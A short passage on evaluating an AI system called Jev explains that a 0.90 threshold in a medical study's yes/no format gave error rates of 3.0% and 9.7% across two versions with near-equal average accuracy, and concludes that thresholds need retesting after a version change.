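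**A threshold needs retesting after a version change.** In the medical study, a threshold of 0.90 in the yes/no format left an error rate of 3.0% with one version of Jev and 9.7% with the other. The two versions' average accuracy differed by less than one point, so a team that compared only accuracy would have kept the old threshold.
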